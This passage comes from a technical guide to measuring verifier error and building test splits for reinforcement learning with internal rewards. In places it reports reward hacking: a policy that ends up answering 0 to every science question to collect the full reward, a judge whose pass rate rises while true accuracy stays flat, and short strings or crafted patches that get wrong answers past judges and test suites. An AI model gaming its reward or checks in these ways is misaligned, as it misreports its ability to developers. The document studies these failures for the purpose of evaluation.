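Published false-negative figures also need careful reading because they can have different denominators. The abstract of *TinyV* (2025) reports that over 38% of model-generated responses "suffer from false negatives". According to Gupta and Joshi, this means that 38.5% of about 226,000 rejected answers were correct. A false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that the checker rejected. If a checker with no false positives accepts 60 of 100 answers, and 38.5% of the other 40 are correct, it has rejected 15.4 of 75.4 correct answers, a false-negative rate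 of 20%. If it accepts only 20 of 100, and 38.5% of the rest are correct, the rate is 61%.

### Test suites and proof checkers

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Its usual error is to accept a wrong program, because the tests don't cover every case. Gupta and Joshi collect several measurements of this error. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, models' scores fell by up to 28.9% when researchers used 80 times as many tests. On MBPP, a similar set, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that a longer suite rejected. Inspection showed that only about half of these programs were wrong, so the longer suite had also rejected correct programs.

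For SWE-bench Verified, which consists of repairs to real software projects, an automated attacker found a known-incorrect patch that passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. This figure is the share of tasks with a hole that a determined search can find, not a false-positive rate, and it is arguably the more relevant number for a training reward. For a held-out suite that the policy never trains against, the false-positive rate on ordinary outputs matters more. Whether tests err by accepting bad patches or rejecting good ones also depends on who writes them. In the same study, 61.9% of the repair tests that a language model wrote were defective and rejected the reference patch.

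Formal proof checkers are appealing held-out verifiers because they check every step of a proof mechanically, but they can't check whether the formal statement expresses the intended problem. If Lean, the most widely used checker in this field, accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from its assumptions. The statement may still be vacuous. For example, a theorem about every number that is both even and odd is true whatever it concludes, because no such number exists. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five Lean benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proved. Vacuous statements inflated scores, and unprovable ones lowered them.

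The risk is greater when a model does the translation into Lean for each answer. One such pipeline in the survey had a precision of 84.5%, so about one in six of the answers it accepted was wrong. The survey gives no false-positive or false-negative rates for Lean alone, and a general figure would mean little because the errors are in each benchmark's statements. Lean is therefore a sound choice for a held-out verifier when it is used with a fixed set of statements that people have checked against the original problems.

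### Model judges

A model judge can recognise an equivalent answer in almost any wording, but it tends to accept too many wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, where a language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based checker on the same set accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. But one reward model accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones, so each judge has to be tested to see which kind of error it makes more often. Short strings unrelated to the task can also make many judges accept a wrong or even empty answer.

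Two benchmarks, both named VerifyBench, can help a developer shortlist verifiers. One tests verifiers that see a reference answer. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of its results, general language models lost about 20 points of accuracy on hard items, while the best systems lost 8. When judges supplied the training reward for a policy, those with an accuracy of 81% or less made it worse, and those with 92% or more improved it. The other VerifyBench covers several fields of science and found that specialised verifiers are more accurate overall but miss valid variants of an answer. Both benchmarks use fixed sets of answers, so neither measures a verifier's error rates on a particular policy's outputs.

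Judging is much easier with a reference answer, because the judge only has to compare two answers rather than solve the problem. A held-out judge should always have the answer key if one exists. For tasks without a key, panels that grade against a rubric raise further problems.

Adding more judges helps less than one would expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how often nine judges were wrong on the same items and found an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of any two. For k judges with correlation φ, the number of independent judges that would be equally informative is

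k_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or about 51 per 1,000, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one per 1,000. No voting rule can recover these items, because no judge gave the right answer. Choosing a judge from another family is therefore a minimum precaution, and it doesn't make the judge's errors independent. A verifier of a different kind, such as an answer checker, is more likely to fail on different items.

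### Correcting a pass rate

A verifier with known error rates can still give a good estimate of accuracy. Let FPR be its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, and FNR its false-negative rate, the share of correct answers it rejects. Define

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts wrong answers as often as correct ones, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that J also matters for training, where random errors in a reward mainly slow learning if J is positive, but learning breaks down at J = 0.

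Let p be the true share of correct answers and q the share that the verifier accepts. Accepted answers are either correct ones that it recognised or wrong ones that it let through:

q = p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR = FPR + Jp

Solving for p gives

p = (q − FPR) / J

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a formula from 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way. Take an observed pass rate of 0.60 and the two verifiers that Cai and colleagues measured:

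| | Rule-based checker | Model verifier |
|---|---|---|
| FPR | 0 | 0.336 |
| FNR | 0.104 | 0.162 |
| J | 0.896 | 0.502 |
| Corrected accuracy p | 0.60 / 0.896 = 0.67 | 0.264 / 0.502 = 0.53 |
| 95% margin of error | ±0.06 | ±0.13 |

The same pass rate from the two verifiers corresponds to true accuracies 14 points apart. The checker's pass rate is too low because it rejects some correct answers, and the model verifier's is too high because it accepts some wrong ones.

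The margins in the last row assume that the verifier graded n = 1,000 answers and that the developer estimated its error rates from m₀ = 100 wrong and m₁ = 100 correct answers with human labels. They follow from a variance formula in Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*:

Var(p) ≈ [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + p² FNR(1 − FNR)/m₁] / J²

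Dividing by J² makes the corrected estimate less precise when the verifier is weak. If people had graded 200 random answers from the policy instead, the margin would be about ±0.07, half that of the corrected model verifier. Lee and colleagues calculate how accurate a judge must be to improve on human grading alone. In the simplest case, with equal error rates, an accuracy near 50% and unlimited judge verdicts, J has to exceed about 0.71, so each error rate must be below 15%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, was accurate enough to beat human grading with the same number of labels. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to do so on an easier benchmark.

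The correction also applies only to averages. It doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong, so it can't fix a measure such as reward accuracy, which compares the internal reward with the true reward rollout by rollout. With the rule-based checker above, 7% of all rollouts (0.67 × 0.104) are correct answers marked wrong, so an internal reward that was right every time would appear only 93% accurate.

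### When the error rates change

The correction assumes that FPR and FNR are the same on the answers being graded as on the labelled sample. The share of correct answers can differ, and Lee and colleagues show in simulations that the estimate stays unbiased even when the labelled sample contains far more or far fewer correct answers than the test set. So a policy that only became right more often wouldn't be a problem. But training also changes which problems the policy solves, how it writes its answers and what kinds of mistakes it makes, and these changes can alter FPR and FNR.

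If the rates have changed by ΔFPR and ΔFNR since the developer measured them, substituting the new rates into the equation for q shows that the corrected estimate is off by

[(1 − p)ΔFPR − pΔFNR] / J

For the model verifier above, a ten-point rise in the false-positive rate adds 9 points to the estimated accuracy. For the rule-based checker, a ten-point rise in the false-negative rate removes 7 points. If these error rates rise during training, the model verifier will therefore overstate the model's improvement and the rule-based checker will understate it.

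The pass rate of Zhou's judge without an answer key rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed at 0.20. At the start, between 0.52 and 0.72 of all answers were both wrong and accepted. Since 0.80 of all answers were wrong, the false-positive rate (FPR) was between 65% and 90%. By the end it had risen to at least 0.74 / 0.80, or 92.5%. If the judge initially accepted every correct answer, its initial FPR was 0.65 and its J was 0.35. Correcting the final pass rate with these values gives (0.94 − 0.65) / 0.35 = 0.83, about four times the true accuracy. This is an extreme case, because the policy trained directly against the judge, but a held-out judge's errors can change for other reasons.

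One such reason is difficulty. Gupta and Joshi report that a verifier without reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Suppose a policy's correct answers come only from these two groups. If the share from the hardest quarter grows from 10% to 40% during training, the overall false-negative rate rises from about 5% to 20%, although the verifier has not changed.

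A verifier's error rates can also vary by language. *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) reports that when exact matching produces almost no false positives, J is roughly the share of correct answers recognised, and that this share differs between Japanese, English and Chinese. A single correction for all languages therefore fails if the policy starts answering in a different language. Using separate error rates for each language or difficulty level corrects only for the differences the developer has anticipated.

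The first and last checkpoints of a run can differ as much as two separate models, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with one set of error rates can make a wrong ranking worse. On the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Mistral Large, as judge, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with shared error rates widened the gap to 33.0 points, with a confidence interval well away from zero. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, produced the same reversal.

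Using separate rates for each model removed the bias from sharing them, but J was so close to zero that the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. A method that relies more on the human labels got the sign right for both judges but overstated the difference. In such a case, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than looking for a better formula.

### A procedure for checking the verifier

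A developer can deal with most of these problems by using two verifiers that fail in different ways and having people label the cases where they disagree. For mathematics with short answers, these could be a rule-based checker, which tends to reject correct answers, and a judge that sees the answer key, which tends to accept wrong ones. For code, they could be a long test suite and a judge that compares the program with its specification. For formal proofs, Lean checks the proof and a person or a judge checks the statement.

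Both verifiers grade the same answers, which sorts them into four groups. People then label a random sample from each group without knowing the two verdicts or which checkpoint the answer came from. In an invented example with 1,000 answers:

| Checker | Judge | Answers | Labelled | Correct among labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accepts | accepts | 560 | 100 | 98 |
| rejects | accepts | 130 | 100 | 55 |
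| accepts | rejects | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| rejects | rejects | 300 | 100 | 3 |

Scaling each sample up to its group gives 549 + 72 + 9 + 9, or about 638 correct answers, an accuracy of 64%. The checker alone would have given 57% and the judge 69%. The checker rejected about 80 of the 638 correct answers (FNR 13%) and accepted 12 of the 362 wrong ones (FPR 3%). The judge's FNR is 3% and its FPR is 19%. The margin of error on the accuracy for these 1,000 answers is about two points. It would have been about four if the 310 labels had gone to randomly chosen answers.

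Labeling answers from the two groups where the verifiers agree is the only way to find errors they share. If the developer trusted every agreement, the estimated accuracy would barely change, but the checker's false-positive rate would appear to be 0.3% instead of 3%. Even if 100 sampled answers that both verifiers accept all turn out to be correct, the true error rate in that group could still be as high as 3%.

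The developer should do this on fresh outputs from the starting model and again on outputs from the end of training, then correct each checkpoint's accuracy with its own rates. Pooling the two sets of labels because the rates look similar is risky when the gain is small. On MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions, where Fiedler found no clear difference in J between the two models, using shared rates turned a true gap of 0.3 points into an apparent gap of 6 to 9 points in the other direction. If the rates at the start and end of training clearly differ, the developer should also label outputs from the checkpoints in between, especially the one where accuracy appears to peak. A corrected accuracy below 0 or above 1 is a strong sign that the rates no longer apply at that checkpoint, unless the true value is close to that limit.

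An audit often finds faults that are easy to fix, such as a checker that rejects answers ending in a full stop. After a fix, the developer has to estimate the checker's error rates again and use the new version to regrade every checkpoint, including the untrained model. Otherwise the change in the checker would look like a change in the policy.

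## Building in-distribution and out-of-distribution test splits

A reliable verifier can still give a misleading result if the test set leaves out the tasks on which the model got worse. In *PRISM*, Ghimire, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B for six passes over the 7,500 training problems of MATH, with self-certainty as the only reward. The model's accuracy on the school word problems in GSM8K fell from 68.6% to 1.1%, but its accuracy on the programming problems in LiveCodeBench fell only from 13.5% to 12.9%. A benchmark of only programming problems would have shown almost no change.

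A benchmark therefore needs several test splits. An in-distribution split contains new tasks drawn in the same way as the training tasks. An out-of-distribution split contains tasks that differ from the training tasks in a stated way, and its results are easiest to interpret if they differ in only one way. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with a majority-vote reward on the questions of each test set in turn. Accuracy rose from 50.7% to 62.3% on MATH-500 but fell from 39.5% to 10.9% on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro. The MMLU-Pro set is multiple-choice, covers other material and has 1,351 questions instead of 500, and any of these differences could explain why accuracy fell.

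### Splits that change one thing

For fresh problems of the same kind, the developer sets aside a random sample before training. Problems from the same template or software project should all go to the same side, because they are close to duplicates. The sample also has to be large enough. If the policy solves problem i with probability p_i, and the developer samples k answers to each of n problems, the variance of the measured accuracy is

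[Var(p_i) + mean(p_i(1 − p_i)) / k] / n

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 15 problems correctly and a 10% chance on each of another 15. The standard error of its accuracy is 9.1 points with one answer per problem and 7.4 points with 16. Sampling more answers per problem can't make up for having too few problems, although comparing two checkpoints on the same problems is more precise.

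A split of harder problems needs a definition of difficulty that doesn't depend on the policy, such as competition level or a difficulty setting in a puzzle generator. Failure by leading models is a weaker basis, because the resulting set will look hardest for models similar to the ones that failed. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the Apex set as 12 competition problems that the best models of the time could not solve. With only 12 problems, each is worth 8.3 points.

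Problems easier than the training set are also worth including. When Ghimire and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the harder DAPO problems with self-certainty as the reward, its MATH-500 score rose from 61.4% to 69.8%, but its GSM8K score fell from 57.1% to 46.6%.

A new domain often brings a new answer format. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* tests models trained on mathematics on science benchmarks, including SCP-Hard (open answers) and GPQA-Diamond (multiple-choice). By the time its training reward levelled off, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had gained between 2 and 4 points on SCP-Hard and lost 4.3 on GPQA-Diamond. SCP-Hard has only 50 questions, so the difference could be noise, but it could also be an effect of format. A developer can test format separately by rewriting the same problems in another format, such as multiple-choice.

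The false gain that comes from learning the expected answer format also appears in real training runs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on MATH with certainty rewards and sorted its answers to MATH-500 by correctness and format:

| Training step | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
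| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

A strict grader would count 28 more correct answers at step 20, although the model actually got two fewer right. (The paper gives 235 as the number of right answers at step 40, but its own entries show that this is the number of wrong ones.) Formatting changes can also lower measured accuracy. It fell suddenly when Ghimire and colleagues used a separate judge model as the only reward and the policy stopped putting its answers in the required box. The developer should therefore score every split twice, once with the format requirement and once without it.

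A split of problems published after the policy's training data ends should go by when each answer first appeared anywhere, since a new test set can contain old problems. Such a split guards against memorised answers. The original *MathArena* (2025) found strong signs of memorisation on AIME 2024. MathArena now includes ArXivMath, a set of final-answer questions taken each month from new research papers. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues explain in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) that they changed the method in August 2026 to get harder questions. A lower score on the August edition than on the spring ones could therefore reflect difficulty instead of date, so a date split should use editions built in the same way.

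### Problems where the most common answer is wrong

On most problems that a policy can solve, its most common answer is right, so rewarding agreement looks like rewarding correctness. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRUER*, audited a majority-vote run on MATH-500 and found that 94% of rewards were correct in the last stretch of training. Of the errors, 82% were wrong answers that received a reward. A separate split for problems where the most common answer is wrong keeps the many easy cases from hiding these errors.

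The split should contain problems that the policy sometimes answers correctly. In an example from Shen and colleagues, 18 of 32 rollouts share a wrong answer, 10 are right and 4 give other wrong answers. The vote rewards the 18 and penalises the other 14, so only 4 of the 32 rewards are correct. If instead 6 rollouts shared a wrong answer and the other 26 gave different wrong answers, 26 rewards would be correct, but there would be no right answers for training to suppress. The share of problems where the vote is wrong but at least one rollout is right equals Pass@32 (the share with at least one right answer in 32 rollouts) minus the vote's accuracy on the same rollouts. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, a wrong vote need not lead to a harmful update, and this split shows whether it does.

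For certainty and self-judgement rewards, the equivalent is a problem on which the highest-scoring rollout is wrong. Such problems can be common. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B estimated the probability that each of its answers to MMLU-Pro questions was correct. The quarter of answers with the highest estimates were right 32.1% of the time, compared with 35.4% for all answers.

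Selecting problems by their failures creates a statistical trap called regression to the mean. Some votes are wrong only because of an unlucky sample, and these tend to correct themselves when the developer samples again. Take 1,000 problems with two possible answers each. The policy is right with probability 0.6 on 700 of them and 0.3 on the other 300. A vote of nine rollouts will be wrong on about 187 problems from the larger group and 270 from the smaller one. The results for these 457 problems, with no training at all, are:

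| | Rollouts used for selection | Fresh rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one answer | 32% | 42% |
| Accuracy of a vote of nine | 0% | 36% |

A developer who used the first column as the baseline would attribute a ten-point gain to the reward. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) measured a similar effect in model rankings by picking the best model on half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring it on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the winner's score on the first half was off by 2.38 points on average.

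More rollouts reduce the share of problems selected by bad luck, but with a vote of 65 rollouts that share would still be about one in ten. If the developer keeps only the problems that a second, independent vote of 65 also gets wrong, it would fall below one in a hundred. The baseline should then come from a third set of rollouts.

A split chosen from one model's errors is also unfair to that model in a comparison. To compare policies, the developer can select problems using a panel of models from several families, none of them under test. The selected problems should be ones on which most of the panel votes for a wrong answer but at least two models sometimes find the right one. The developer can use published results for a first screening. AIMS's *MathArena Platform*, from a Stanford laboratory, has the attempts of 68 models on 1,414 items, and AIMS's *MathArena* has those of 104 models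 on 1,734 competition items. To check whether a reward harms one policy, the developer should also mark the held-out problems on which that policy's own majority answer is wrong.

The panel should be older than the policies it helps to test. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) selects tasks using past runs and evaluates the selection only on later ones, so future results can't influence the choice. In its data, newer models solved some of the tasks that older models had failed, mostly the easiest of them, so the split needs occasional updating.

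Selecting problems where the majority answer disagrees with the answer key also collects mistakes in the key, so people should check the key for every selected problem. Suppose 20 of 1,000 keys are wrong, and the majority answer is wrong on 150 of the other 980 problems. The majority answer will also disagree with nearly all of the 20 wrong keys, so the share of wrong keys rises from 2% in the full set to about 12% in the split.

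### Results across model families and domains

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* is the broadest test so far of how results vary with the model and the domain. It covers Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion, which were trained on a trillion more tokens of mathematical text, and instruction-tuned Llama models with 3 and 8 billion. The models probably saw different amounts of each of the three domains in pretraining. MATH contains competition-style problems, SCIENCE contains physics, chemistry and biology questions, and GRAPH contains two kinds of generated puzzle. Each model trained only on problems it had solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts. This filter requires an answer key and removes problems the model never solved in those attempts, so it probably makes internal rewards look better than they would on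 unfiltered data.

In the scarce-data condition, the study trained models on 8 to 2,048 problems with correct rewards. It defines saturation as the first step at which the average training reward reaches 99% of its maximum. With eight mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to saturate and gained 29.7 points on MATH-500 by then. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct took 55 steps and gained 10.8 points.

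In the noisy condition, the researchers replaced some of the correct labels with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Most models tolerated 30% wrong labels. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% on MATH and SCIENCE, but Qwen on GRAPH and Llama on MATH and SCIENCE got worse at 50% and above. On MATH, Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast whatever the share of wrong labels, so the decline could not be detected from the reward curve.

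The self-supervised condition used 1,024 problems and either a majority-vote or a self-certainty reward. Majority voting gave lasting gains only to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on MATH and SCIENCE. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting.

Trained with majority voting on SCIENCE, Qwen2.5-3B improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, every rollout gave 0 as its final answer and earned the full reward. In one of the two rollouts printed in the paper, the model correctly calculates that a sugar solution needs 68.4 g of sucrose. In the other, it derives the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel. It still answers 0 in both, and a judge that looked mainly at the reasoning might have accepted them. A multiple-choice version of the same questions, with no option 0, would help show how much of its ability the model had kept.

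Models generalised best when their pretraining had covered the domain well and their reasoning supported their answers. The study calls this second property faithfulness and used a language model to grade it. Variety of output was not a useful predictor, since Llama's answers on MATH were more varied than Qwen's but often didn't follow from the reasoning. To test this explanation, the researchers trained the Llama 3B base model on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then fine-tuned it on worked reasoning. It now improved in all three conditions. Fine-tuning on final solutions alone failed with scarce data and with majority voting. This is good evidence that preparation before reinforcement learning matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of faithfulness, because training on worked reasoning also makes answers longer.

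Another weakness of the comparison between families is that the Qwen models were base models, which have had only pretraining, while the Llama models had also been trained to follow instructions.

### Base models, instruction-tuned models and the length of a run

Zhang and colleagues' *No Free Lunch* compares both versions of one model, Qwen2.5-3B, under the same self-certainty reward:

| Training step | Base, MATH-500 | Instruct, MATH-500 | Base, GSM8K | Instruct, GSM8K |
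|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.4% | 63.6% | 64.9% | 86.0% |
| 20 | 58.3% | 62.1% | 77.8% | 82.1% |
| 40 | 52.6% | 59.1% | 75.6% | 80.2% |
| 80 | 45.4% | 49.6% | 67.0% | 74.5% |

The base model improved and then declined, while the instruction-tuned one only declined. The paper attributes this difference to entropy. Mixtures of the two models' weights improved if their initial entropy was 0.49 or higher, but hardly improved if it was 0.44 or lower. Mixing weights also changes other properties, so entropy may not fully explain the difference. A benchmark can still easily record initial entropy, because measuring it requires no labels.

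The limit may apply mainly to certainty rewards. Starting from the same Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct model, Wang and colleagues raised MATH-500 accuracy from 63.5% to 70.9% with majority voting, while an entropy reward lowered it to 56.5%. They trained on the test questions, so the result doesn't show that the gain extends to new problems. A benchmark should include both versions of at least one model, and more than one model family.

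Confidence also remains usable for different lengths of time in different set-ups. In the PRISM experiment with Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose under all three certainty rewards during the first pass over the training data (about 50 steps) and then fell. Negative token entropy failed first, then length-normalised log-probability, then self-certainty. The correlation between reward and accuracy over the 300 steps was close to zero, and self-certainty stayed high as accuracy fell. In *No Free Lunch*, accuracy typically peaked near step 20, a third of the way through the first pass. In the weak-supervision study, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained with self-certainty collapsed on MATH after about 200 steps, which was more than 12 passes over its smaller training set. No safe limit in steps or passes carries over between set-ups, so the developer should evaluate the model on every split at short intervals from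 the start.

### New tasks and new answers

A change of tasks is easy to confuse with a change in the policy's own answers. In the science run, the training problems stayed the same, but the policy's answers changed until every one was 0. A benchmark that tested the reward only on answers from the starting policy would have missed this, no matter how many new tasks it included. New tasks are still needed, because if the trained policy is tested only on familiar ones, a reward that works in mathematics but fails in code could go unnoticed.

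The developer can separate the two by measuring how often the reward ranks a correct answer above a wrong one in all four combinations. With invented numbers:

| | Starting policy's answers | Trained policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 75% | 58% |
| New domain | 66% | 45% |

The new domain alone causes a 9-point drop, and the new answers alone cause a 17-point drop. Together they cause a 30-point drop, 4 more than the sum, so neither test could replace the other. With a certainty or self-judgement reward, training also changes the model that computes the score. Having the trained model score the starting policy's answers shows how much of the drop comes from this change.

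### An example for mathematics and code

Suppose the policy is an open-weight model whose training data end before December 2025. MathArena has published about 2,600 ArXivMath-style training questions from older papers. The developer uses 1,600 of them without their answers for training and holds back 1,000:

| Split | Tasks | Size | Held-out verifier | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind | Random sample of the questions left after removing the harder split | 700 | Rule-based checker, and a judge with the key | Gain on fresh problems |
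| Wrong majority | Part of the same-kind split | About 150 | The same, with keys checked by people | Loss of correct minority answers |
| Harder | Questions that a panel of other models solves least often, but sometimes | 300 | The same as for the same-kind split | Gain beyond the training difficulty |
| New format | Same-kind questions rewritten as multiple choice | 300 | Exact match on the letter | Dependence on answer format |
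| New date | ArXivMath, December 2025 to June 2026 | 230 | The same as for the same-kind split | Gain without memorised answers |
| New domain | Programming problems, half from before December 2025 | 400 | Long test suite, and a judge with the specification | Transfer to code |

The wrong-majority problems come from the held-out sample because removing them from the training set would make the vote look more reliable than it is. The two halves of the code split separate the effects of domain and date. For the date split, the developer needs to confirm that the training questions were built the same way as the earlier editions. At 50% accuracy, with one answer per problem, the standard error is about 2 percentage points for 700 problems and 4 for 150, so the wrong-majority split can detect only large changes.

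The sets must also suit the policy's ability. On the October 2026 edition of ArXivMath, Dekoninck and colleagues report 45.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, so its score has room to rise or fall. GPT-6.1 Sol scores 90.4%, so a developer with a policy that strong should switch to ArXivLean, a set of research statements to prove in Lean. Its September edition has 53 problems, and the best score is 47.2%. ArXivLean would probably be too hard for a small policy. The smaller models in the weak-supervision study never solved a GRAPH puzzle in 16 attempts, and a split on which the policy starts at zero can't show a decline. A short pilot run on each split before training will show whether the starting accuracy is far enough from both 0% and 100%.

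## Scoring the reward on a fixed set of answers

The developer can also use the pilot run for a first test of the reward, before any training. For every prompt in each split, they sample a group of answers from the starting policy, as large as the groups planned for training. They compute each answer's internal reward from the policy's own signals and get its true reward from the held-out verifier. Comparing the two shows how well the internal reward separates right answers from wrong ones. Several measures of this separation are in use, and the same reward can score well on one and poorly on another.

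### Label accuracy and reward accuracy

For a majority-vote reward, label accuracy is the share of prompts on which the winning answer is correct. Reward accuracy is the share of rollouts whose internal reward equals their true reward. With N prompts, G rollouts per prompt, internal rewards r and true rewards z,

label accuracy = (1/N) Σ_x 1{â_x is correct}

reward accuracy = (1/(NG)) Σ_x Σ_i 1{r_xi = z_xi}

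Suppose a policy answers a problem eight times and is wrong every time. Two rollouts give 12, and the other six give 7, 9, 15, 20, 31 and 40. The answer 12 wins the vote and becomes the label, so the two rollouts that gave it are wrongly rewarded. The other six correctly get a reward of 0, which makes the reward accuracy 6/8, or 75%. The rewarded answers have an advantage of +1.73, against −0.58 for the others, so training makes 12 more likely. The true rewards are all zero and would not have changed the policy.

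If all eight rollouts instead give 12, reward accuracy drops to 0%, but the rewards are equal, so there is no gradient. This group does no harm, yet it scores lower than the earlier group, which does harm and scores 75%. Eight correct answers would score 100% and also produce no gradient. Because easy prompts often produce such groups, the developer should also compute reward accuracy on only the groups in which the internal rewards differ.

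If each problem has one correct answer, a correct vote makes every reward in the group correct. When the vote is wrong, the errors are the m rollouts that share the winning answer and the k rollouts that are right but go unrewarded:

reward accuracy of a group with a wrong vote = 1 − (m + k)/G

When wrong answers are scattered, m stays small, which explains a result from test-time reinforcement learning. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the AIME 2024 problems with a majority-vote reward. At the start, only 37% of the labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. They call it a "Lucky Hit" when a wrong answer gets the correct reward because it differs from the wrong label. By the formula, the winning and correct answers together made up only about 13% (0.08/0.63) of the rollouts on problems where the vote was wrong.

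The 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because the untrained model was right only 12.9% of the time, so a reward of 0 for every rollout would have been about 87% accurate. The share of rewarded answers that were right is a better guide. The most common answer made up 16.6% of all predictions. If 16.6% of rollouts were rewarded, 12.9% were correct and 8% were scored incorrectly, then 5.9% were wrong but rewarded and 2.2% were right but unrewarded, so about a third of the rewarded answers were wrong. This estimate is rough because Zuo and colleagues measured the 12.9% at a lower sampling temperature than they used in training. The reward was still informative, with J (one minus its false-positive and false-negative rates) at about 0.76, compared with 0 for a constant reward. Training raised accuracy on the same problems to 40.2%.

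The gap between the two accuracies varies by method. *TR-ICRL* (2026), which gives the model its rewards as messages instead of updating its parameters, reports a label accuracy of 16.56% and a reward accuracy of 71.71% on AIME 2024. The reward errors here equal 34% of the answers on problems with a wrong vote, so the wrong answers were much less scattered. A benchmark should report false-positive and false-negative rates beside both accuracies, to show whether a high reward accuracy reflects more than the fact that most answers are wrong.

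Label accuracy also depends on the number of votes. A developer can separate the two kinds of error that Wang and colleagues distinguish by computing label accuracy once with the training group size and once with several hundred votes. Most errors that remain in the larger vote occur because the policy's most likely answer is wrong, not because of unlucky sampling.

### Ranking answers to the same prompt

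Certainty rewards almost never equal 0 or 1, so reward accuracy would need an arbitrary cut-off. Within-prompt pairwise accuracy avoids this. It is the share of pairs, each with one correct and one wrong answer to the same prompt, in which the correct answer has the higher reward. If C is the set of correct answers to prompt x and W the set of wrong ones,

PA_x = (1/(|C||W|)) Σ_{c∈C} Σ_{w∈W} [1{r_c > r_w} + ½ · 1{r_c = r_w}]

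The benchmark score is the average of PA_x over prompts, and 0.5 is chance level. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the same quantity when computed on one prompt: the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one. The rank-biserial correlation puts it on a scale from −1 to 1:

ρ = 2 · PA − 1

When the reward is 0 or 1, ρ within a prompt equals J. In the 17 × 23 example from the first section, the correct answer, 391, ties with 401 and scores below both copies of 381, so PA is 0.5/3 = 0.17 and ρ is −0.67.

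The rule for ties matters because a majority-vote reward produces many of them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy so that a tied reward counts as an error if the two answers differ in quality, which gives a constant reward a score of 0 instead of 0.5.

Pairwise accuracy also ignores groups in which every answer is wrong, such as the eight wrong answers above, because they have no correct answer to compare with a wrong one. If a policy is right 10% of the time, 43% of its groups of eight have no correct answer. A majority-vote reward still changes the policy on such a group whenever some answers agree and others don't, and a certainty reward almost always does. The benchmark should therefore also report the share of groups in which the true rewards are all equal but the internal rewards are not.

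Groups with only correct answers cause a milder version of the problem. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests for it with questions that have several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

### Why pooled scores mislead

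Computing AUROC on the answers to all prompts together mostly measures how well a signal ranks answers to different prompts. With 400 prompts, only about one pair in 400 contains two answers to the same prompt. A signal can order the other pairs well just by detecting which prompts are easy.

Two other common measures have the same weakness. Calibration error puts answers with similar scores into bins and compares the average score in each bin with the share of correct answers. If bin b holds n_b of the n answers, then

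calibration error = Σ_b (n_b/n) · |average score in b − share correct in b|

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the score and the true reward, so lower is better:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ_i (r_i − z_i)²

Both require a reward that represents a probability, such as the share of rollouts that agree or the model's estimate of how likely it is to be right. An average log-probability would first need to be converted to one.

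Take the confidence score from the first section, which equals the policy's accuracy on each kind of prompt: 0.9 for every answer to an easy one and 0.1 for every answer to a hard one. Suppose half the prompts are easy, and compare this difficulty signal with a correctness signal that gives 0.3 to right answers and 0.2 to wrong ones on easy prompts, and 0.8 and 0.7 on hard prompts:

| Measure | Difficulty signal | Correctness signal |
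|---|---|---|
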